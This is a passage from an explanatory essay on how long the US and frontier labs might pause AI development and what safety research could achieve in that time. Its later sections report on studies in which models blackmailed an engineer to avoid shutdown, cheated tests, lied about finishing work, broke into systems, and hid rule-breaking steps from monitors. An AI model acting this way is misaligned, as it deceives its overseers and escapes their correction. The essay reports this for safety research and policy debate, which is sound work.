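Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact dates. The result also assumes that briefly overtaking a frozen rival is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a Chinese programme that cheated from the first day would overtake the United States, which would still finish the takeoff first after restarting. Such cheating would not be worthwhile if only finishing first counts.

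The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, much longer than the 19 months in Gan's example. Both countries would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities. Catch-up time shrinks only as compute grows, so it would shrink more slowly if the agreement also limited new chips. Both countries could also do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors confirm it. This would make keeping the agreement safer and therefore more attractive, and would extend the limit in Gan's example from 19 months to about 25.

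### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Ahead of a summit in September 2026, their economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,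 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

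Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent later said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

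These contacts could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, and shared testing methods would help if the two countries later negotiated limits. They do not yet slow AI development in either country. An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report, so it would not reveal a secret training run. The two countries would have to let inspectors count chips and examine data centres to detect one, and none of the announced commitments includes such inspections.

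## How much safety does extra time buy, and when is it worth most?

If the United States has about a year to spare, the value of that year depends on what safety research achieves in it. The most detailed attempt to calculate this is *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026). In its main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A year's delay, with nearly all compute going to safety research, reduces this to 8% even if the research is about 30% less productive than expected. If the research achieves nothing, slowing down usually raises the risk.

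### State hazard and step hazard

In Gan's model, the hazard is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to a total, H, of 0.12 over a year. The probability of a catastrophe within that year is

probability = 1 − e^(−H)

or about 11%. It is slightly below 12% because the later months matter only if nothing has gone wrong in the earlier ones.

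State hazard is the danger of using a model of a given capability. Every month of use gives the model more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of creating a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. If the two contribute equally to the 75% risk at full speed, as Gan supposes, the chance of surviving each is 50%. A company that goes half as fast and learns nothing about safety in the extra time spends twice as long with each model. Its chance of surviving the state hazard then falls to 25%, and its overall chance of survival falls from 25% to 12.5%.

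Extra time makes AI safer only if it produces protection. Otherwise it does harm, though less if the extra months come early, while models are still weak. Gan simulated two rules that each delay development by up to a year, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. Compute floors, which act early, raised the risk by about 5 percentage points. A long waiting period for new models, which acts late, raised it by 17.

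### A worked example

Gan's scenario covers the progress from an Automated Coder to a TED-AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company can reach each capability level at most 12 months late without giving a rival the chance to overtake it, so it has 30 months in total. A regulator limits the total hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model:

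hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The shortest time in which the company could meet the limit follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. (A hazard can be greater than 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82, the chance of a catastrophe within a month is 94%.)
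2. To reduce the hazard 57-fold, researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times.
3. With all of the company's compute on safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take about 17 months.
4. The company has 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would be too few, and no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline.

Seventeen months is a minimum, because a company that spent all its compute on safety would never build the final model. The calculation also leaves out step hazard, which requires one more halving if the company develops the final model at full speed.

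Gan's solution is to learn first and develop afterwards. For 12 months the company puts all its compute into safety research and its models stay as they are. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. To do that, it needs the same amount of research compute at each stage as it would have used originally. At full speed it would have used half of its compute, K. Because compute doubles every six months, a year later it has 4K, and the share x that it now needs is given by

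x × 4K = ½ × K, so x = 1/8

The other seven-eighths can go to safety research throughout the 18 months of development. At the productivity Gan assumes, this plan halves the hazard almost 10 times. Meeting the limit takes only 6.8 halvings, so the plan would still meet it at 69% of that productivity.

| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Value customers lose over five years |
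|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | as assumed | 75% | none |
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute on safety | 69% of that | 8% | 13% |
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute on safety | as assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute on safety | as assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The losses over five years look modest because AI services grow so fast that most of their value comes in the later years. Under the 12-month plans in the table, customers get nothing for 30 months. A company with Anthropic's spending commitments could hardly survive that. The 7.5-month plan is easier to imagine, but customers still lose about half the value of the first two years.

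Some of the safety gain requires no delay. In a companion paper, Gan considers a company that keeps developing at full speed and takes compute for safety only from its customers, more of it early than late. This reduces the risk from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The much lower risks in the table require both extra compute and extra time.

### The judgments behind the numbers

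The 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe either. Gan inferred a figure from the project's suggestion that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40%, assuming that such regulation would work like a 12-month pause with an ordinary amount of safety research. On that assumption, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The very low risks in the table therefore depend on a prior belief that safety research works quite well.

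The results are sensitive to that belief. A company that slows down just enough to stay under the monthly limit needs 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity and 25 months at half that productivity. At a quarter, it needs 52 months, far more than the American lead allows.

Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models remains fully useful for protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, learning first would meet the limit only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. Gan is more cautious about extra compute, assuming that raising safety's share from 5% to 100% makes researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast.

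Many people would start from a lower risk than 75%. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk makes each month of delay worth less, but it doesn't change which plans work if the regulator lowers the limit in proportion.

### Does a pause only store up a later jump?

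Opponents of a pause often object that chips and better algorithms would accumulate during it, so AI would advance suddenly when it ended. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire. The AI Futures Project likewise worries that if a long international agreement collapsed, compute that companies had kept out of capabilities research could produce a very fast takeoff.

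In Gan's model, the jump depends on how companies use their compute after the pause. A company that resumes with an eighth of its compute in capabilities research advances at the same speed as it would have a year earlier. If it instead goes back to using half, it has four times as much research compute, which doubles the speed of research. The remaining 18 months of development then take about 11, so a year's pause delays the final model by about five months. The company also passes through the upper half of the capability range, where three-quarters of the danger lies, in about two months instead of three.

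A government that ends a pause therefore has to keep limiting research compute. A company could repeat its old path with 25% of its compute after a six-month pause, 12.5% after one year, and 3.1% after two years. The longer the pause, the tighter the limit has to be and the more a company gains by breaking it. Dean and Larsen expect that auditors' figures can be off by six percentage points, which would make a limit of 3% impossible to enforce.

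Better algorithms would tighten the limit further. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If researchers kept up that rate during a one-year pause, the company would need only about 4% of its compute to repeat its old path, instead of 12.5%. But investors who expected a long pause might buy fewer chips, so less compute would accumulate.

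A jump isn't necessarily more dangerous than steady progress. In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start reduces the risk from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything and the company then rushes to catch up. The risk falls because the company spends less time with each dangerous model. But this result assumes that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous however fast the company takes it. Amodei's case for pacing assumes instead that developers need time at each stage to make the next one safe. Anyone who accepts that argument should worry about the overhang and want limits that outlast the pause.

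### Slowing early or late

The AI Futures Project prefers extra time late in the takeoff partly because more capable models could then help with alignment and governance. Gan's main scenario favours starting early. Gan values a month of pause as

value = (protection gained in a month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start, with an ordinary amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. An early month is valuable because almost all the danger is still ahead and the current model is fairly safe to keep using. By the end of the 18 months, using the current model for a month is about 250 times as dangerous as it was at the start, and little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. From about month 16, pausing makes a catastrophe more likely.

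How long pausing stays worthwhile also depends on what the company does with its compute during the pause. If it moves its research compute to safety, pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If it devotes all its compute to customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, it learns at half the ordinary rate and pausing stays worthwhile only until month 14.8.

Late pauses look better if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if early findings go out of date. Gan tested both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the research compute moves to safety work.

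| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Cut in risk if the pause starts at once | Cut in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| tripled | all | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| unchanged | half | 2 | 44 points | 44 points |
| tripled | half | 9 | 45 points | 48 points |

Waiting until month 9 lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points in the case that most favours waiting. If productivity is unchanged and all early knowledge stays useful, Gan's formula implies that waiting raises the risk from 15% to 24%. Someone who doesn't know which case holds therefore loses less by starting early.

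Rules that act early were also more reliable when Gan tried ten assumptions about how safety research works. Compute floors reduced the risk under all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The effect of a waiting period ranged from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase.

Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that developers should move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and then slow down ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Before AGI exists, researchers have to work with weaker systems that may differ from it in important ways. Once they have AGI, they can test it, adjust it and use it to speed up their own work, which Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". Safety progress then slows as the easiest discoveries run out.

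In Bostrom's example, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months after AGI exists, then by 25% over the following year, which cuts it almost in half overall. Five years of research before AGI, with risk falling 5% a year, would cut it by only 23%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best timing for people alive today if AGI would otherwise be five years away. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, developers should build AGI as soon as they can and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. If it is 80%, they should take the full five years and then wait another 2.2 years.

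Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about how dangerous it is to have a powerful system that nobody has launched. In Bostrom's basic model, the finished system does no harm while researchers study it. In Gan's model, a company needs a great deal of safety knowledge to keep the final system running safely for even a month. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that some of the danger begins before release. A late pause is a good plan only if the company can keep the model switched off or securely contained while people work on it.

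There are also practical reasons to start early. The AI Futures Project points out that a government planning to slow down later may change its mind, or recognise a dangerous milestone only after companies have passed the next one. Early pacing also sets a precedent and gives officials practice. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about strict pacing now. Some think it would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help only slightly.

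Carlsmith doubts that one well-timed pause is the right goal. He prefers rules that apply at every new level of capability and let development continue once it meets the safety standard for that level. Companies could also do much of the early safety research without using any of the permitted delay, as in Gan's companion paper, and save it for a stage when they find something alarming.

### The cost of delayed benefits

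About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it still increases life expectancy as long as

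(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. For pacing, the relevant question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the waits that maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
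|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly. Fast research soon finishes the work, and when research is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the starting risk is very high.

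The waits are short partly because Bostrom's formula allows a great deal of risk. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, then under the formula it is best to launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. The formula also counts only people now alive. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

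Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. But about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise, but the lower rate is right for the first few years of a delay.

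Carlsmith considers another year of delay worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk of waiting. For people now alive, the risk of waiting is a 0.75% chance of dying during the year. For humanity's long-term survival, it is the chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, which Carlsmith puts at about 0.1% a year. Delay therefore has to cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

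Gan's formula can show how a one-year pause would do on this test. The table assumes that the company pauses for 12 months at the start, moves its research compute to safety during the pause, and then develops AI at its original speed.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Cut in risk at Gan's assumed productivity | Cut in risk at a tenth of that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 points | 7 points |
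| 25% | 22 points | 4 points |
| 5% | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |

Most of these reductions are well above Carlsmith's range. In the least favourable case, a year's pause is only just worthwhile for people now alive, though it would still clearly help humanity's long-term survival. The table leaves out rivals that don't slow down and any harm the pause itself causes. Even so, anyone who objects to a one-year pause because it would delay medical progress has to believe that the risk is only a few percent or that safety research achieves almost nothing.

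A year's delay would also cause fewer deaths than the total number that occur in that year. Bostrom doesn't expect AI systems just short of AGI to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients worldwide. If medical researchers used existing models to reduce deaths in the meantime, waiting would do less harm. But some people who would otherwise have lived to receive a cure will probably die before it arrives, and they will mostly be old or seriously ill. Bostrom notes that such people have reason to want AI sooner than the young and healthy do.

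Economists' answers depend heavily on how much people value becoming richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses slang for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, compares faster growth with a risk of extinction and varies how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If it loses value quickly, even enormous growth justifies very little risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. The acceptable risk is much larger if the value falls slowly, and it then rises with the rate of growth. In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

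Bostrom writes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. One reader on the forum LessWrong nevertheless expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. Its tables give that argument limited support. In them, launching at once is best when the risk is low or safety research barely reduces it, but in many other cases the best wait is longer than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

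Delay can also last too long. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, and Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence. Some advocates would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts. That standard is too strict by Carlsmith's test, under which a pause should end once the harm from another year of delay would outweigh the reduction in risk, even if some risk remains.

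## What could safety researchers do with the time?

The value of a delay depends on what safety researchers can do with it. Amodei thought they could do little with one in 2023, when models were too weak for them to learn much from. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

Today's models misbehave often enough to study. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that, given an impossible coding task, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lies about having finished in 29% of attempts. Researchers can trigger this behaviour on demand, change the training and see whether it becomes rarer.

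The best reply is that today's models may also be the wrong ones to study. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that most current models are already pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably trust the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those of an average person, but is still very worried about future models. People can still check most of what current models do, so a method that works on them may fail once models are far more capable than their overseers. In that case, Amodei's comparison to doing human psychology on bacteria would apply to today's experiments too.

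Even so, the time would be of some use. Researchers can imitate the later problem on a small scale, for example by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. Some lessons have also carried over from one generation of models to the next, as Anthropic's work on blackmail shows.

### Training that shapes a model's values

In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models did this. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of chats without tool use. When a test gave them control of a company's email, they seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

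The researchers used three tests that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples.

| What the training examples show | Tokens of training data | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| no extra training | none | 22% |
| an AI resisting a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| the same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
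| the same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| an AI advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because the training differs so much from the tests. In the training examples, the user rather than the AI faces the dilemma, and the AI only gives advice. The model trained this way also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on examples that resembled the tests improved the test scores but didn't make the model behave better in other situations.

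The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests. But Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes new failures in frontier models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers.

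In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the blackmail results, which show that some training carries over to very different situations. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which training will carry over, and Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

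Researchers need time for this work more than compute, since three million tokens is a tiny amount of training data. They have to try many sets of examples and test each one in situations unlike those examples. They also have to keep up with the rest of the company. Kutasov and colleagues note that the tasks used to make models more capable are changing and multiplying quickly, so safety training that worked on the last model may not work on the next. Slower capabilities research would give safety researchers fewer changes to catch up with.

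### Looking inside models

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan, and warned that AI was ahead of this research and advancing very quickly. Two company teams have since become less ambitious. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's team spent 2025 moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

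Safety staff can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This is easier than examining the model's internal activity, but it is becoming less reliable, which is one reason for the hurry. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need tools that detect bad intentions from a model's internal activity alone.

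Researchers already use interpretability to investigate incidents, because explaining an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. But they still cannot read a model's thoughts completely enough to certify that it has no hidden aims.

Time is probably the tightest constraint here. An extra year or two would cover the 6 to 18 months that Anthropic's team allows for its current projects, so pacing could let the team finish them before models become much harder to read. Fully understanding how models work would probably take longer, and the teams now give that goal less priority.

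### Testing for hidden misbehaviour

Besides staging temptations, researchers run automated audits, in which one AI model talks to another at length and tries to provoke bad behaviour. These audits are good at finding faults but cannot show that none remain. Claude Opus 4.5 got a perfect score for avoiding blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

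A search for past misbehaviour can miss incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to report quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Staff came across the set in August while preparing material for METR. A slower, more careful search might have found the fourth break-in sooner.

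Tests also lose value when developers train on them. The model learns to pass but keeps the underlying fault, and the developer loses a warning sign. Researchers therefore need a steady supply of new tests that developers keep out of training and that are realistic enough that a model doesn't recognise them as tests. AI can generate many scenarios, but skilled people still have to judge whether a test measures anything that matters, so they are probably the main constraint.

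### Checking training pipelines

A training pipeline is the sequence of data, practice tasks and rewards that produces a model. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to assess pipelines as well as finished models, because a fault in a pipeline can recur in every model it produces.

Kutasov and colleagues describe how Anthropic now traces a fault to its source:

1. Researchers propose possible causes.
2. They test each one, for instance by training a model with and without a suspect set of practice tasks.
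3. They look for a remedy that also works on tests unlike anything in the training.
4. They apply it to a full-sized training run and watch for side effects.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, whether training for capabilities had produced it as a side effect, or whether safety training had left a gap. The experiments mostly supported the last explanation. They also exposed a fault in a separate model that Anthropic used to score answers during training. When the researchers let this model choose the training examples, the results were worse than with a simple filter. They think the scoring model was bad at recognizing how an AI should behave in such situations.

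A company can find a fault in a model without being able to remove it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in reports on earlier models.

Compute matters more here than in the other lines of work. Researchers may have to train a model twice to test one suspected cause, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. The blackmail experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. A company that gave a quarter of its compute to safety could repeat many such experiments on larger models.

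### AI models as safety researchers

AI could relieve the shortage of alignment researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Their Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in the experiment on weak supervisors. According to Anthropic, this took 800 hours of work and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

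Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the same idea to ten known faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked its code, and the agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small model. Each method's score on a benchmark was

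share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing some versions of a fault and ignoring the rest.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers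 earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favors the agents. They could learn from one attempt to the next, whereas each person submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of 5 points, the top one would look about 13 points better than it really was. The tests on unseen benchmarks are more convincing, because luck on one set of benchmarks shouldn't carry over to another.

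Chen and colleagues detected cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. The figure doesn't include any cheating that the monitoring missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

These experiments suggest that AI can already greatly speed up the repair of known, measurable faults. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets the more ambitious goal of AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Developers using such a system could do at least as well as people working without AI, and much faster, but they would first need good reason to trust its work.

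### Why work that nobody can check is the hard part

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people had already chosen the faults and built the benchmarks. But deciding whether the next model is safe requires judgements that can't be checked against known answers. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that AIs doing safety research could get these judgements wrong even if none of them were trying to sabotage the work, and everyone might then believe that a dangerous model was safe.

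Nobody can safely test what matters most, which is whether a very capable model would cause a catastrophe if it had the chance. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests and deliberately flawed small models, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the very capable model.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. But if there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes every test fail, perhaps because the model can detect when it is being tested, the chance of missing the danger is at least 5%, more than 150 times as high. Adding more tests with the same flaw would not bring it below 5%.

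Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those made by AI agents to be harder to find. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share blind spots. Training also rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve. If reviewers catch most obvious errors but few subtle ones, training will remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones.

In most sciences, experiments eventually expose mistakes. Physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake this way, because the experiment that exposes it could be the release of a dangerous model.

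Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI systems to do research that people can't check. Developers could train them on tasks with checkable answers and rely on the skill carrying over, but that requires the kind of generalisation that Lindsey finds unreliable. Or they could improve supervision, for instance by splitting a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Existing versions of this approach have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share flaws. Extra time might be most valuable here, because better methods for checking AI research would make all later automated research more useful.

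### One or two years, or many?

Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two, wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland doesn't think researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with help from AI. He calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

Part of the disagreement is about how safe is safe enough. An extra year could cut a large risk in half and still leave far more than Lifland would accept. But they also disagree about how much of the remaining work AI can speed up. Suppose the work would take people W years, AI can do a share c of it s times as fast, and the rest has to proceed at human speed. The time needed is

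W × (c/s + 1 − c)

If the work would take humans ten years and AI does 90% of it ten times as fast, it would take 1.9 years in total, about what Amodei hopes to gain. If AI can speed up only half of it that much, it would take 5.5 years, and even infinitely fast AI would only cut that to five. The ten-year figure is made up, and nobody knows the real one or how much of the work humans could check.

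The blackmail problem gives each side some support. Claude Opus 4 showed the behaviour in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same tests about six months later. At that rate, researchers could repair several known faults in a year or two. But by the following summer Lynch and colleagues had found four other kinds of misbehaviour in frontier models, so researchers who fix one fault still know little about how many others remain.

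Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but not that the same approach will work for superintelligence. Hubinger is also doubtful. Axios reported that he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". The evidence so far supports the claim that a year or two would bring useful progress on today's models, but it does not show that this would be enough for superintelligence.

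Carlsmith argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. He also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and focus almost entirely on slowing AI down. He thinks learning how to make AI safe, especially automated alignment researchers, is worth a serious effort even if alignment turns out to be difficult.

### How the time could be wasted

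Safety research can end up mainly improving capabilities. Methods that stop models from inventing facts or keep them on their assigned task also make them more useful. Chen and colleagues' system could probably improve coding or mathematics if given different benchmarks. A company under pressure would be tempted to favour safety projects that also help it compete, and to neglect those that might give it a reason to withdraw a profitable model.

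Gan finds that this risk matters when a regulator has to set the share of compute for safety before knowing how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, fixing the share in advance does little harm if safety work improves only safety. If it also improves capabilities, the wrong share can do much more harm. Measuring every safety project's effect on capabilities could partly address this. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model clearly less capable, and a regulator could also flag methods that made it much more capable.

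A fixed pledge of compute can also become a smaller share of a company's total as the company grows. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of what it started with is less than 1% of its total after three years. A pledge for an extra year of safety research should therefore be a share of the compute the company has during that year.

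Researchers could waste the time even while acting in good faith. They might train models to pass the existing tests, as Anthropic did at first with blackmail, and report a success that doesn't extend beyond those tests. AI agents could produce far more research than people can read. Investigating past incidents could also occupy the people who might have prevented the next one. These investigations are worth the effort if they reveal a cause in the training pipeline, but less so if they only explain a single event.

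### Milestones

The number of papers or chips devoted to safety would not show that researchers had used the time well. Better evidence would come from things they can't do reliably today:

| Milestone | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers predict in advance how a change in training will affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and are usually right. | Alignment training often generalises poorly. |
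| An outside team spends three months looking for new kinds of serious misbehaviour in a frontier model and finds none. | Lynch and colleagues described four new kinds in the summer. |
| Auditors find flaws that another team has secretly trained into a model, without reading its written reasoning. | Written reasoning is becoming less informative, and audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour. |
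| After a serious incident, the developer finds the cause in training and shows that removing it stops the behaviour in a full-sized model. | Anthropic largely did this for blackmail. |
| Reviewers catch subtle errors that organisers have planted in AI-written safety research. | Monitors catch some cheating, but nobody knows how much they miss. |

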